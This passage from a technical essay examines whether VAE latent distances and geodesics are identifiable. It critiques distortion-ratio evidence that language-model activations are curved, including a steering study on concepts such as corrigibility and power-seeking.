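For Gaussian variables whose mean and variance both depend on u, k is 2. The seven days of the week would then be enough for at most three latent dimensions. Under mild further conditions, the true variables can be recovered, except that their order and a separate transformation of each one remain undetermined.

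In a test with five latent variables and 40 groups of 1,000 points, the iVAE's codes had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true variables. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the variables.

*I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the guarantee requires of training: an infinitely flexible model, unlimited data, an encoder that can match the true posterior, and the best possible ELBO. The encoder requirement is hard to reconcile with the argument from right angles, which works only because a diagonal encoder can't match most posteriors.

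*Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE* (Zhou and Wei, 2020) adapted the method to recordings from brain cells. Its pi-VAE models spike counts and uses a task variable as u, such as the direction of a monkey's reach. On artificial data, it recovered the true latent layout fairly well, whereas an ordinary VAE often distorted it.

The real recordings came from 192 cells while a monkey reached in eight directions, and had no known true layout to compare with. The pi-VAE and the ordinary VAE fitted new data almost equally well, with average log-likelihoods of −123.0 and −123.4. Zhou and Wei judged the pi-VAE's latent space more interpretable, reasoning that if the truth is structured, a more identifiable model should look more structured. This reasoning is plausible, but it does not test whether the coordinates are right.

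They acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to verify and that real data may violate them. One assumption can be checked by counting directions. Their model had four latent dimensions, so if both the mean and the variance depend on the direction, the theorem requires at least nine directions, and the monkey had eight. The guarantee would then not apply, but this doesn't prove that the coordinates are wrong, because the theorem gives only sufficient conditions.

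The pi-VAE's usual codes also combine the recording with the label, which by itself helps separate the eight directions. Zhou and Wei can compute codes from the recording alone, and these were still reasonably accurate on artificial data. Anyone using weekday labels this way would need to plot these label-free codes before treating seven separate clusters as a finding.

### Which labels could serve for activations?

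Researchers choose the text that a language model reads, so they can easily record many candidates for u, such as token position, the task in the prompt, and the language and source of the text. Token position takes hundreds of values, more than enough to meet the counting condition when the number of latent dimensions is moderate.

Even a single latent dimension requires three label values if its mean and variance both depend on the label. The paired answers of Raval and colleagues provide only two, so they are not enough.

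Token position could also violate the theorem's assumption that the label affects an activation only through the code. Later tokens have more context to draw on, so position can affect parts of the activation that the code leaves out. The noise around the decoder's output would then change with position, but the theorem requires it to be independent of the label.

Independence is also doubtful, because topic and writing style are still related at a given position, as are many other things a model might represent. Task labels may explain too little. If a label changes only the centre of each group, the latent axes can still rotate between training runs.

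The choice of u can also make the argument circular. If u is the number of characters in the current line, training encourages the latent codes to vary with that number, so finding the character count in them would be weak evidence that a VAE can discover it. The label is more useful for identifying other variables whose distributions change with it.

### Matching dimensions between runs

Without such labels, researchers can train the VAE several times and compare the results. They first have to match the latent dimensions, because dimension 3 in one run may correspond to dimension 8 in another, possibly with the opposite sign. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) call this label switching in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. They recommend training several VAEs and aligning their dimensions with a greedy matching procedure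 before averaging the interpretations.

One of Lang and colleagues' tools describes each latent dimension by its effect on the output. It varies one dimension while holding the others fixed, decodes the results, and records how much each output feature changes, which gives each dimension a profile across features. The method doesn't require knowing the true factors, and they tested it on tabular and image data.

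For activations, these profiles can miss differences between latent dimensions because variances have no sign. If one latent dimension raises two activation coordinates by equal amounts, and another raises the first and lowers the second by that same amount, the two directions are perpendicular but have identical profiles. Comparing signed decoder directions, or the codes that two runs give to the same activations, would avoid this.

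Khemakhem and colleagues compare codes by correlating every latent dimension with every true variable and choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation. The same calculation works between two runs, but it can't correct for every kind of mismatch. If one run's axes are rotated 45 degrees relative to the other's, the best pairing has correlations of only 0.71, although the plane and all distances in it are the same. For the twisted model, every correlation between old and new coordinates is below 0.1 in absolute value, so the two models would appear almost unrelated by this measure, even though they model identical data.

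One can instead allow a more general map between the runs before measuring the match, but a good match then means less:

| Map allowed between the two runs | What a close match shows that the runs share |
|---|---|
| Reordering and sign changes | The individual axes |
| Rotation | Distances and angles, but not axes |
| Any invertible linear map | Which codes lie on a common line or plane, but not distances |
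| Any smooth invertible map | The information in the codes and the topology of their layout |

### When every run agrees

Close agreement on the axes would show only that they don't depend on the random seed. They could still come from the VAE's design rather than the language model, because every run shares the same prior, kind of encoder and usually γ. In the earlier example of two features 60 degrees apart, a linear VAE would return their sum and difference in every run, so the runs would match perfectly after reordering even though none of them found either feature.

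Retraining the language model as well would be a harder test, since the activations would change. But the VAE's inductive biases would be the same for both language models, and these biases could still produce the same kind of latent layout for each.

A more informative comparison changes the suspected cause of the axes, the diagonal encoder. Rolínek and colleagues did this by letting their encoder represent correlations between latent coordinates. If the axes of an activation VAE stayed the same after this change, the diagonal encoder could not fully explain them.

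Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous, because training may have found different structure each time, or it may have found the same surface and given its points different coordinates, as in the twisting example. Syrota and colleagues therefore compare distances along the decoded surface instead of coordinates, since the twist doesn't change those distances.

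## Can distances in the latent space be made trustworthy?

Well-fitted VAEs can assign different codes to the same activations, but their decoders have to produce the same activations from those codes. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) therefore measure a latent path by decoding it and taking the length of the decoded path. They argue that distances between the codes themselves are hard to interpret because they have no units and depend on details of the networks.

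Under certain assumptions, perfectly fitted models agree on the decoded lengths. But whether those lengths are right depends on what the decoder does where there are no activations, and on whether ordinary distance between activations matters for what the network computes.

### The length of a decoded path

Suppose a code z moves by a very small step dz. The decoded point f(z) then moves by J dz, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix containing the rate at which each activation coordinate changes with each latent dimension. The squared length of this movement is

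‖J dz‖² = dzᵀ (JᵀJ) dz

The matrix g(z) = JᵀJ is the pullback metric. Its diagonal entries are the squares of the stretching factors sⱼ used in earlier sections. Adding up the small steps along a latent path z(t), with velocity ż(t), gives the length of the path:

length = ∫ √(ż(t)ᵀ g(z(t)) ż(t)) dt

The shortest path between two codes is a geodesic, and its length is the geodesic distance.

For example, a decoder with one latent dimension can draw an arc of a circle of radius 2:

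f(z) = (2 cos(z²/4), 2 sin(z²/4))

As z increases, the decoded point moves at speed z, so g(z) = z². The codes 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced, but the decoded path from 1 to 2 has length 1.5 and the path from 2 to 3 has length 2.5. Codes 1 and 3 are therefore 2 apart in latent space and 4 apart along the arc. The straight line between their decoded points has length 3.37, but it leaves the arc.

Relabeling each code as w = z² changes the codes to 1, 4 and 9, so the latent distances become 3 and 5. The decoded point now moves at a constant speed of ½, and the two path lengths are still 1.5 and 2.5.

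The same happens with the twist from the previous section, which increased the distance between two codes from 1 to 3. If the original decoder preserves all distances, the straight line between the twisted codes decodes to a winding path of length 8.7. The geodesic between them is curved in the latent space and still has length 1.

With more than one latent dimension, a computer has to search for the shortest path. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024) point out in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* that solving the differential equation for geodesics is often unstable on learned surfaces, and that searching a grid of codes is impractical beyond three dimensions. They instead draw a smooth curve between the two codes, divide it into steps, and adjust it to minimise the sum of the squared lengths of the decoded steps, which approximates the curve's energy. For a single decoder,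 the curve with the least energy is also the shortest and has constant speed.

Arvanitidis and colleagues tested whether distances measured through the decoder are more useful than straight-line distances between latent codes. They trained VAEs on three groups of handwritten digits and clustered the codes with k-means, using each kind of distance. Switching from straight-line to decoder-based distances raised the score for how well the clusters matched the digits from 78 to 94 percent for 0, 1 and 2, from 78 to 90 percent for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65 to 81 percent for 5, 6 and 9. Straight-line distances did worse because the codes formed a nearly round Gaussian cloud, as they would in any well-fitted VAE. The decoder still separated the digits because its output changed rapidly between them.

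### Two coordinate systems on one surface

In 2025, Syrota and colleagues proved that geodesic distances are identifiable under certain assumptions. Suppose two models, a and b, give the same data distribution, and their decoders cover the same surface without ever mapping two codes to one point. Each code z in model a then has exactly one counterpart A(z) in model b, namely the code that decodes to the same point:

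f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z)

By the chain rule, J_b J_A = J_a, where J_A is the Jacobian of the map A between the latent spaces. Multiplying each side by its own transpose gives

J_Aᵀ (J_bᵀ J_b) J_A = J_aᵀ J_a

The right side is the metric of model a, and the left side is the metric of model b written in model a's coordinates. Every path, including the shortest one between two points, therefore has the same length in both models. Angles, volumes and curvature agree for the same reason. The two latent spaces are like maps of one country in different projections, which give a town different coordinates but don't change the length of the country's roads.

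Straight-line distances between codes don't have this guarantee. Syrota and colleagues show that these distances can be identifiable only if the surface is flat in the sense that a rolled-up sheet of paper is. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) trains VAEs on single-cell data to make straight-line latent distances approximate geodesic ones. This makes distances quick to compute, but it builds flatness into the model, so such a VAE would be a poor tool for finding out whether activations are curved.

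### Where the assumptions can fail

The proof needs a smooth decoder and a bounded region of latent space, which are mostly technical conditions. Three others matter more:

- The decoder is injective, meaning that it never maps two codes to the same point.
- Its Jacobian has full rank, so moving the code in any direction moves the decoded point.
- The decoders of both models cover the same surface.

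Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that VAEs need not satisfy the first condition, since an ordinary neural network can fold its latent space or make it cross itself. Suppose the activations form a figure eight and the VAE has one latent dimension. At the crossing, the curve learned in one training run might continue straight, while the curve learned in another turns into the neighbouring branch. Both curves pass through nearly the same points but in a different order, so the distance along the curve between two activations can differ greatly between runs.

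An inactive latent dimension violates the second condition, because moving along it leaves the output unchanged. Removing such dimensions fixes this, but the remaining ones must still describe the same surface in every run, which they can't do if their number changes between runs. That number may depend on how training started, as it did in Lucas and colleagues' VAEs for faces.

The third condition is reasonable for models that fit perfectly and assume the same noise. A Gaussian prior gives every part of the latent space some probability, so the data distribution constrains the whole surface. But a finite sample constrains the sparse parts only weakly. One such part is the surface that a VAE with two latent dimensions has to stretch across the inside of the hoop. Two runs could fit the hoop equally well but fill the inside differently, and they would then give different lengths for any path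 that crosses the inside.

### Short cuts through empty regions

Hauberg (2018) shows in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* that geodesics tend to take paths through regions without data. If the data lie on a hoop, a smooth decoder fills the hoop with something close to a flat disc. For a hoop of radius 1, the straight path between opposite points has length 2, while the path around the hoop has length 3.14. The geodesic takes the shorter path across the hole, so it doesn't follow the hoop.

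A decoder whose output is nearly constant away from the data is even worse. Its metric is close to zero there, so crossing the region adds almost no length to a path. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports". VAE training encourages these short cuts because the encoder's noise penalises steep decoders, and an empty region contains no data whose reconstruction would require a steep one.

Hauberg tested several decoders on 200 points from a bent loop in a 1,000-dimensional space, with added noise. He fixed the codes around a circle, so the true geodesics were arcs of that circle. For each decoder, he compared the lengths of the estimated and true paths, and measured the largest gap between the two:

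| Decoder | Correlation between path lengths | Average largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, no uncertainty | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE with an ordinary variance network | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE whose variance grows away from the data | 0.983 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.86 |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of functions whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The geodesics roughly followed the circle with that model and the third decoder, but were almost straight with the first two decoders.

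Simple geometry explains the high correlations for the straight paths, which Hauberg found somewhat surprising. For two points separated by an angle θ on a circle of radius 1, the arc has length θ and the straight line has length 2 sin(θ/2). For randomly chosen pairs, the two lengths have a correlation of 0.98, so a high correlation doesn't show that the geodesics follow the data.

The ordinary VAE outputs a variance, but its network learns a low variance around the hoop and interpolates it smoothly across the hole, so the variance is wrongly low where there is no data. Hauberg compares this to estimating the temperature at the equator from two precise readings at the poles. Interpolating the uncertainty too would make the estimate look very certain.

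Arvanitidis and colleagues had already proposed the remedy used in the third row. Their metric, averaged over the decoder's noise, has two terms:

g = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

Here J_μ is the Jacobian of the decoder's mean output, and J_σ is the Jacobian of its standard deviations. The inverse of the variance is modelled as a sum of bumps centred on groups of codes. Away from the codes, the bumps fade and the standard deviation rises, which makes paths through empty regions longer. If the decoder has a single fixed γ, the second term is zero and does not lengthen these paths.

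The distances depend on how quickly the bumps fade, which the researcher chooses. To keep every geodesic on the hoop in the flat-disc example, the penalty has to make paths inside the hoop more than π/2 (about 1.57) times as long. If the data have a real gap, as between the weekday clusters, the distance across it depends largely on the size of the penalty.

### Using disagreement between decoders

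In 2024, Syrota and colleagues replaced the bumps with an ensemble of decoders. They train one encoder with several decoders that start from different random weights, picking one decoder at random to update with the encoder on each batch. The decoders learn to give similar outputs near the data, but their outputs can differ in regions without data.

Disagreement makes a path longer if one averages the squared speeds of the decoders. Suppose a small step across an empty region moves the output of one decoder 3 units in some direction and the output of another 3 units in the opposite direction. The average output doesn't move, so a metric based on it would give a length of zero. The average squared movement is 9, which gives a length of 3. In general,

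E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀ E[J] + cov(J)

where E is the average over decoders and cov(J) measures how much their Jacobians vary.

The shared encoder gives each activation the same code for every decoder. Without it, averaging the metrics can mix unrelated places in activation space. In the linear example with variances of 100 and 4, γ = 1 and the decoder gains are 9.95 and 1.73. Two equally good VAEs could put these components in opposite orders, so a step of 1 along the first latent axis would have length 9.95 in one VAE and 1.73 in the other. The averaged metric gives 7.14, which is wrong for both. Raval and colleagues average metrics at the same z across independently trained VAEs, each with its own encoder, so their distances may have this problem.

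Even with a shared encoder, geodesics under the averaged metric did not follow the data as closely as Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg had hoped. They suspect that the ensemble underestimates uncertainty because all its decoders train on the same data. Decoders with the same design may also fill a hole in similar ways, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that activations occur there.

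Their solution is to use different randomly chosen decoders for the two ends of each step. The expected squared length of a step is then

‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + v₁ + v₂

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average outputs at the two ends, and v₁ and v₂ are the total variances between decoders there. This increases the penalty for disagreement, but the variance terms don't shrink when the steps get shorter.

For example, if a path has length 2 and the variance is 0.02 everywhere, then with 10 steps, movement and disagreement each contribute 0.04 per step. With 100 steps, movement contributes only 0.0004 per step, while disagreement still contributes 0.04. As steps are added, avoiding disagreement comes to matter far more than keeping the path short, so the chosen path depends partly on the number of steps. With a true pullback metric, this dependence would disappear once the steps were small enough.

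### What thirty training runs showed

If geodesic distances are identifiable and latent distances are not, the geodesic ones should vary less between training runs. In 2025, Syrota and colleagues tested this on two kinds of data. For each kind, they trained 30 models from different random starts, each with an ensemble of eight decoders, and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model. They then computed the coefficient of variation for each pair, which is the standard deviation across the 30 models divided by the mean.

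The first kind of model had two latent dimensions and a decoder designed to be injective, and was trained on three classes of handwritten digits. The second was an ordinary VAE with 64 latent dimensions, trained on photographs of faces. Its decoder might not have been injective, but the team checked that its Jacobian had full rank.

Geodesic distances varied less in both cases, with t-statistics of −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. The paper reports p-values of 1.00 because it made lower variation the null hypothesis. Failing to reject a null hypothesis is not evidence for it, but the usual test, with lower variation as the alternative hypothesis, would have strongly favoured lower variation. The t-statistics probably overstate the certainty, since all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and are not independent.

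In a similarly designed comparison, distances from the earlier ensemble study again varied less than those from the method of Arvanitidis and colleagues. The t-statistics were between −15.3 and −16.8 for two latent dimensions and −6.5 for 50.

These results are good evidence that decoded lengths are more stable than latent distances. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiments used paths chosen with two randomly drawn decoders per step, while the theorem is about a single decoder's metric. The t-statistic was larger for the faces, even though the VAE trained on them is not guaranteed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

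In the face example shown in the paper, the geodesic and the straight latent path also decoded to very similar images, so much of the gain in stability may have come from measuring lengths in image space rather than from following the geodesic. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher reported in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) that VAEs for faces and house numbers learn surfaces with little curvature. Hauberg thinks this flatness is most likely an artefact of ignoring uncertainty. The later face experiment included uncertainty, and the geodesic was still nearly straight in the example shown, so the flatness may be partly real.

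Stability alone is easy to achieve. Syrota and colleagues note that a rule giving every pair of different points a distance of 1 would be perfectly identifiable and almost useless. The straight-line distance between the original activations is also stable, because it doesn't involve a VAE. A geodesic distance adds the extra length caused by following the surface. In the arc example, the geodesic distance is 4 and the straight-line distance is 3.37, so the extra length is 0.63. A 5 percent error in the geodesic distance would be 0.2, almost a third of that extra length.

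Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starts and described each image by its decoded distances to a small set of reference images. Using only these descriptions, they matched 10,000 test images between the two latent spaces almost perfectly. This supports the idea that the two autoencoders had learned nearly the same surface, at least where there were data.

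To save computation, Yu and colleagues measure the decoded length of the straight latent path instead of searching for the geodesic. They checked this shortcut on 100 images from each of two data sets, and the energies of the two kinds of path had rank correlations of at least 0.99. That is enough for matching images, but it doesn't show that the paths are alike. On the hoop, the lengths of straight lines and arcs have a rank correlation of 1 because both increase with the angle. The autoencoders also had no measure of uncertainty, so the geodesics may have crossed regions without data.

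### When every run agrees on the wrong distance

Identifiability means that perfectly fitted models of the same kind agree with each other, but their distances may still not match those between the activations. In a linear VAE, where distances can be calculated exactly, encoding and then decoding a difference along a component of variance λ multiplies it by 1 − γ/λ.

Take two activations that lie 2 units apart along one of three components:

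| Variance of the component | Distance for γ = 0.1 | Distance for γ = 0.4 | Distance for γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

For a given γ, every optimal run gives the same distances, whichever way its latent axes point. But the distances change with γ, and for the weakest component they can be far too small. With three latent dimensions and data that have only these three components, the VAEs with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.4 both fit the data distribution exactly. Their distances still differ, which is consistent with the theorem because it assumes that both models have the same noise.

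Nonlinear VAEs can also learn a surface with more dimensions than the data, as Koehler and colleagues' VAEs often did. An extra dimension can create a shortcut between two points on a curved sheet. Retraining won't reveal the error if every run adds the same dimension.

There may be no correct distance to recover between separate clusters. If weekday activations form seven separate groups, no path through the activations connects Monday to Tuesday. A VAE with a continuous latent space still returns a finite distance between them, but that distance reflects how the decoder fills the gap, even if many runs return nearly the same value.

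### Which differences between activations count?

Even if the surface is exactly right, its distances depend on how one measures length in activation space. The metric g = JᵀJ uses ordinary Euclidean distance, in which a change of 1 counts equally in every coordinate. A more general version is

g = Jᵀ G J

where the matrix G sets how much each coordinate and each combination of coordinates counts. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that a pullback metric inherits the weaknesses of the distance it starts from. For images, Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor guide to what people see, because it can respond strongly to changes nobody would notice.

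Activations have a similar problem, because rescaling a coordinate and adjusting the weights applied to it changes distances but not the network's outputs. If two activations differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, they are 1.41 apart. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 makes the distance 10.05. The theorem applies separately to VAEs fitted before and after the change, and does not establish which distance is better. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, as often happens in language models, it can dominate the geodesic distances too.

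Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distance affects the results. They argue that a distance is usually easier to choose for data than for latent codes, because most data come with units of measurement. This is reasonable for physical measurements, but activations have no such units. Their scale depends on training, and a large difference in one direction may have no effect on later layers while a small difference in another has a strong effect.

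## Do measured distortion ratios show that language-model activations are curved?

Raval and colleagues used a VAE's distances to test whether activation space is curved. For pairs of activations, they divided the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance between the two latent codes. They call the result the distortion ratio:

R = d_geo(z₁, z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

Distortion ratios far above 1 do not show that language-model activations are curved, because perfectly flat data can produce them too.

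### Five hundred pairs per concept

The team measured the ratio for four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility, which here means accepting modification or shutdown by human operators. They used a language model to write multiple-choice questions with two contrasting answers, which gave them 5,682 to 8,268 labelled examples per concept.

For each concept, they trained an ensemble of VAEs on activations from one layer and drew 500 random pairs of activations. They encoded both members of each pair and found the geodesic between the two codes by minimising the path's energy.

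The paper plots the four distributions of R against a line at 1, but its text gives no averages or ranges. It reports many regions where R is much greater than 1, and systematic differences between concepts. Based on these results, Raval and colleagues reject the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. In a summary for Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, they write that "LLM activation space isn't flat".

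### What the ratio would be for flat data

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the problem. Take a linear decoder, f(z) = Wz + m. Everything it produces lies on a flat surface. Its metric WᵀW is the same everywhere, so its geodesics are straight lines, and

R = ‖W(z₁ − z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

In the earlier linear example, R is the decoder's gain in the direction from one code to the other. With variances of 100 and 4 and γ = 1, R ranges from 1.73 to 9.95, depending on the direction. If the data are Gaussian, it averages about 6.9 over random pairs. The ratios would be broadly distributed and all above 1, even though the data are not curved.

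This happens because R divides a distance in activation space by a distance in latent space, and the two have different units. The KL term gives the latent codes a spread of about 1, however widely the activations vary. When γ is small, the gain along a component is close to the standard deviation of the activations along it. For flat data, R therefore mostly measures how widely the activations vary.

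This could explain why R differs between concepts. If the activations for one concept spread twice as far as those for another, and γ is small for both, R will be about twice as large. It could also explain differences between layers, since the residual stream tends to grow from one layer to the next.

Separate clusters can raise R even further. Suppose the activations form two tight groups 10 units apart, and a VAE with one latent dimension assigns negative codes to one group and positive codes to the other. Codes at −1 and 1 then have R = 5, and codes at −0.1 and 0.1 have R = 50, even though the decoded path is straight in both cases. Raval and colleagues' data sets contain equal numbers of the two kinds of answer, so about half of random pairs would cross any gap between them.

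The paper's figure caption says that R would stay near 1 for a space that is "locally linear and isometric". An isometric decoder preserves distances. A linear decoder does this only if all its gains are 1, which nothing in the VAE's objective enforces. Ratios far from 1 therefore rule out a decoder that is both linear and isometric, but the decoder may still be linear.

### Comparing activation distances with activation distances

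The remedy is to measure both distances in activation space. Divide the geodesic length by the straight-line distance between the two decoded points:

C = d_geo(z₁, z₂) / ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖

For a single decoder with the metric JᵀJ, the numerator is the length of a path between these two points, so C can't be less than 1. With a linear decoder, C is exactly 1. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) uses the same comparison to explain curvature. The distance along a surface equals the straight-line distance if the surface is flat, and is longer if the surface is curved.

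The table compares the two measures on the flat examples above and on the arc of radius 2 from the previous section. Relabelling with w = z² changed the codes 1 and 3 on that arc to 1 and 9.

| Data | Codes | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, along the component with variance 100 | Any two that differ only along it | 9.95 | 1 |
| Flat, along the component with variance 4 | Any two that differ only along it | 1.73 | 1 |
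| Two clusters on a straight line | −0.1 and 0.1 | 50 | 1 |
| Arc of a circle | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.19 |
| The same arc, relabelled | 1 and 9 | 0.5 | 1.19 |

The lowest R in the table belongs to a curved path, and the highest belongs to a straight one.

C also has a different scale from R. For random pairs of points on a circle, C averages 1.17 and reaches at most 1.57, for opposite points. The average is 1.14 on an ordinary sphere and close to 1.11 on a very high-dimensional one. Even strongly curved data may therefore give values only slightly above 1. Much larger values would require a surface that doubles back on itself, like a tightly wound spiral.

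C is unstable when two decoded points nearly coincide, so such pairs should be left out. It can also miss curvature when the geodesic crosses a region without data. For example, if the decoder fills the hoop with a flat disc, the geodesic between opposite points runs straight across the disc and C is 1, although the data are curved.

Penalising uncertain regions can keep the path on the hoop, but it also adds length unrelated to bending. One could use the penalty only to choose the path and then measure the path's length with a single decoder and no penalty, but the result would still depend on the strength of the penalty.

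Even a reliable distortion ratio above 1 would not refute the linear representation hypothesis, because a concept can have a useful direction even if the activations that vary with it follow a curve. For example, the line-length curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku bends through several dimensions, but a linear probe predicted the character count almost perfectly.

### Averaged metrics and decoder variance

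The way Raval and colleagues train their VAEs also affects the reported ratios. They average the metrics of separately trained VAEs, without the shared encoder used in the method they cite from Syrota and colleagues.

In the linear example, two VAEs that order the components differently have an averaged gain of 7.14 in every direction, so R is 7.14 for every pair. Mixing the VAEs would also make the corrected measure, C, inaccurate. If one of the VAEs supplies the codes and the decoded points, C is 4.1 for a pair that differs only along the weaker component and 0.72 for a pair that differs only along the stronger one, when it should be 1 for both. C should therefore be computed with either a single VAE or decoders that share an encoder.

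Readers also can't tell whether the metric behind the plotted ratios includes the decoder's variance. The metric in the main text has an extra term, J_σᵀJ_σ, for the standard deviations, but the one in the appendix is only JᵀJ.

The difference could be large. Suppose that for each unit of z, a decoder's mean moves 3 units in a straight line and its vector of standard deviations changes by 4. Under the main text's metric, the length per unit of z is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 3, the distance between the decoded means, gives a ratio of 1.67, even though the means lie on a straight line. For a fair comparison, the denominator of C would also have to include the change in the standard deviations.

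### Other ways to measure curvature

On flat data, R is mainly a ratio of two measures of the same straight line's length. When γ is small, the latent distance in a linear VAE is close to the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the difference along each principal component by the data's standard deviation along that component. R is then roughly the ordinary distance divided by the Mahalanobis distance.

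*PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent personas, tests for unequal spread and curvature separately. It compares how well several distances predict whether personas behave alike. Comparing ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance tests whether unequal spread matters. Comparing Mahalanobis distance with Isomap distance, which is measured along paths through a graph of neighbouring points, is meant to test for curvature.

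In the second comparison, the Isomap version both measures distance along the graph and omits the correction for unequal spread. Comparing ordinary distance with Isomap would isolate the effect of following the graph.

Graph distances can also exceed straight-line distances without any curvature. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) divides graph distance by straight-line distance for text embeddings from four models. Both distances are measured in the embedding space, so the ratio resembles C. The average ratio was between 2.35 and 2.41 in all four models when the graph connected each point to 10 neighbours, and between 1.82 and 1.84 with 30 neighbours.

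Flat data could give similar values. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, almost all pairs of points are about the same distance apart. If two points are not linked directly, a path through one intermediate point is about twice as long as the straight line, and a path through two is about three times as long. Adding links allows paths with fewer steps, so the ratio falls. A ratio near 2 therefore needs a comparison with flat data that have the same number of points and a similar spread, although this does not show that the embeddings are flat.

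Mabrok instead used a local measure, the share of variance in a small neighbourhood that lies outside its main flat directions. This share was around 10⁻⁵ in every layer, which Mabrok takes to mean that a flat patch approximates each neighbourhood well. The activations could still bend strongly over longer distances. For example, an arc of about 1.4 degrees on a circle of any size would also give 10⁻⁵.

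One can also avoid using latent distances. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths through activation space with two alternatives. One follows a geometry estimated from naturally occurring activations. The other uses a distance that measures a change in the activation by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. With seven possible answers, at most six independent directions of change can affect those probabilities at any point, so the method adds a small ordinary distance to account for changes in the remaining directions.

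### Spheres and steering

Raval and colleagues ran two other experiments that do not depend on how R behaves in language models. In the first, they generated data with known curvature by placing two groups of points on patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, mapping the points into 512 dimensions with a random linear map, and adding a little noise. The ratio of geodesic to Euclidean distance rose as κ increased from 0.1 to 20.

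This shows that such a ratio can respond to curvature, but not that a high ratio implies curvature. The amount of bending between two points also depends on how much of the sphere the data cover. Two points 60 degrees apart have a C of 1.05 whether the sphere's radius is 100 or 0.5. If R is calculated as it was for the language models, it also depends on how much the random map stretches the data.

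The team used the same spheres to test Curveball steering, their method for moving activations along curved paths. It uses kernel PCA rather than a VAE. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2, this amounts to running PCA on the coordinates and the products of pairs of coordinates. The method takes a straight step in the resulting space and maps it back to activation space, where it can become a curve. It also adds back the part of the original activation that kernel PCA could not reproduce.

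Linear steering instead adds a fixed multiple of the difference between the two groups' averages. The two methods performed similarly for κ below 2, but for κ above 10, points steered with Curveball stayed about three times closer to the data than linearly steered points. Curveball came at least as close as linear steering to the centre of the target group in 72.9 percent of the conditions.

The comparison confounds curvature with size. At κ = 20, the sphere is 200 times smaller than at κ = 0.1, but the range of steering strengths is the same. A push that is large compared with the data would also carry points off a small flat patch. Curveball maps points back in this experiment by taking a weighted average of the training points, so the result, apart from any restored remainder, can't leave the region those points surround.

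The second experiment steered two small language models on four behaviours and four styles. The behaviour scores are the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer. The style scores are the increase in another language model's ratings of the responses, on a 100-point scale.

| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball |
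|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons for behaviours, but in only three of the eight for styles, with one tie. These results are reasonable evidence that a single fixed push is often not the best way to change a behaviour. They don't support the abstract's claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering.

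They also don't show that the distortion ratio predicts where Curveball will help. The paper plots the ratio for only four concepts, and Curveball's only loss on a behaviour and its largest gain were both on corrigibility, in different models.

The gains do not require a curved surface either. When Raval and colleagues clustered Llama's activations for non-corrigible answers, each cluster had a different best steering direction. Curveball's pushes also fell into distinct groups. Several flat clusters, each needing a different push, could produce this pattern. Kernel PCA can adapt to such clusters as well as to a smooth curve.

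### Lower ratios for worse reasoning

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio to compare good and bad reasoning in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*. To motivate GeoFaith, their system for training language models to reason more reliably, they plot distortion ratios for pairs of "faithful" reasoning traces, pairs of "unfaithful" ones and mixed pairs. They report that low-quality reasoning "can exhibit lower distortion ratios", which they interpret as more direct paths through the latent space, but they give no averages in the text. GeoFaith's scores and training rewards use the decoder's uncertainty about the final state rather than distortion ratios.

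Their setup avoids some of the problems with the earlier study. They appear to use several decoders on one latent space, and their loss does train the decoder's variance. Both kinds of reasoning share that latent space, so an overall difference in units can't explain why one kind has lower ratios.

The VAE is trained on 256 principal components of the activations, each rescaled to variance 1. The rescaling removes the unequal variances of the linear example. For flat Gaussian data, every gain would be at most 1, so even the baseline for R would not be exactly 1.

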